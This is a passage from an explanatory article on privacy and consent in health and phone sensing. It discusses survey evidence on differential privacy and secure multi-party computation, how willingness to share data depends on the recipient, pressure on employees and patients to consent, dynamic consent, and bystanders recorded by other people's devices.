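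The respondents had no way to check any of these promises, so a company could gain the same trust with a false or empty one. Wang and Dubey call this risk "privacy washing". An advertisement that mentions differential privacy might reassure customers even if the guarantee hides only one minute of their data.

Secure multi-party computation also sounds reassuring to people. He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, and analysed 795 of them, about checking hiring software for discrimination, which requires data on traits such as ethnicity. On a scale from 0 to 100, average acceptance was 76 if the data were anonymised and encrypted, and 86 if they were also split so that no single party had full access.

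Here too, people were rating a protection as it was described to them. A survey can show that people like the idea of splitting data, but finding out who sees each answer requires an analysis of the system. In the protocol that He and colleagues describe, a trusted third party creates the shares, so it handles each person's true answer first. In the earlier stress-rating example, each phone splits its own score, and no outsider ever has it.

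In the same survey, people's priorities depended on how the question was asked. When they ranked seven features of the system directly, privacy protection came first and payment came last. When they chose between complete designs, payment of up to $5 mattered most, with a weight of 24% compared with 15% for privacy protection. Every design already included anonymisation and encryption, so this result doesn't prove that people would sell their privacy for $5. The choices were also hypothetical, whereas the South Korean students made a real decision about their own data. Most of the students who had withheld some of their data turned down the extra money.

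### Why patients may want monitoring, and why employees may not

Many people have good reasons to accept sensing. For example, a patient whose suicidal thoughts intensify for only a few hours at a time may reasonably want a system that could detect this between appointments. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* cites a survey of 1,300 American wearable users in which 82% were willing to share health data with their clinical team. It reports that users often feel empowered by their devices, but questions whether they are.

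People's behaviour supports this to some extent. In the Frankfurt study, most of the patients kept rating their mood for months while a watch and phone recorded them. These patients know the harm a relapse does, and it would be patronising to assume that they agreed only because they misunderstood the risks. Wang and Dubey also cite earlier findings that people are more willing to donate health data if they or a close relative have the disease under study.

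However, acceptance depends on who would receive the data. In a German survey reported in *Health data sharing in Germany*, about 57% would share health data for research with health insurers and 43% with public research institutions, but 66% would not share it with technology companies. The high figure for insurers may reflect Germany's public insurance system, in which contributions depend mainly on income, not health. *Sharing health data for research purposes* (Dotter, Haug and colleagues, 2025) also found high willingness to share in a German telephone survey, again depending on the recipient.

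Patients who want to share data from a consumer watch only with a clinic usually have to share them with the manufacturer too. According to the review for clinicians, most users don't know where their data are stored or who has access.

There is less evidence on employees. Lee and colleagues cite a study of people who shared their step counts at work. It found that concern about such seemingly harmless data can grow as the social context changes. A survey at the start of a wellness programme could easily miss this later concern.

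The pressure to consent also makes employees' agreement hard to interpret, and He and colleagues note the argument that job applicants may be unable to consent freely either. Researchers can learn what staff really think from an anonymous survey, but not from a signed form in a personnel file. Patients can face similar pressure. Someone allowed to leave a psychiatric ward early only if they wear a tracker can't choose as freely as a survey respondent can.

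### Agreeing to an inference that doesn't exist yet

The students in the StudentLife study agreed to share their phone data in 2013, and researchers were still training new models on it in 2026. No consent form in 2013 could have described those models or what they would infer. Anyone who lets an app store their step counts today has the same problem, because they can't weigh up a diagnosis that nobody yet knows how to make from that data.

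Broad consent forms cover future uses only vaguely, while narrow ones soon become outdated. Lee and colleagues suggest "dynamic consent", in which people use a digital platform to change or withdraw their permissions over time. This would also help people who forget what they are sharing. After only a month, most of the students they interviewed no longer remembered which data the app had collected. In their study, students had to choose what to release before the recording began and couldn't change their choice during it.

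Dynamic consent can't recall a public dataset that others have already downloaded, and removing one person's influence from a trained model is difficult. Frequent requests are also tiring, and people who receive ten a day may soon accept them all without reading. Monteiro and colleagues warn that approving every action by an outside tool could become an unmanageable burden, although their participants wanted that control.

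Even perfect consent from a device's owner wouldn't cover the people around them. A microphone picks up whoever is talking nearby, Bluetooth scans detect other people's phones, and call logs include the people the owner talks to. The student who worried about his weekly visits could withhold his location, but releasing it would also have revealed the address of his girlfriend, who wasn't a participant and hadn't been asked for consent. The survey questions above are mostly about people's own data and rarely about being recorded by someone else's device.
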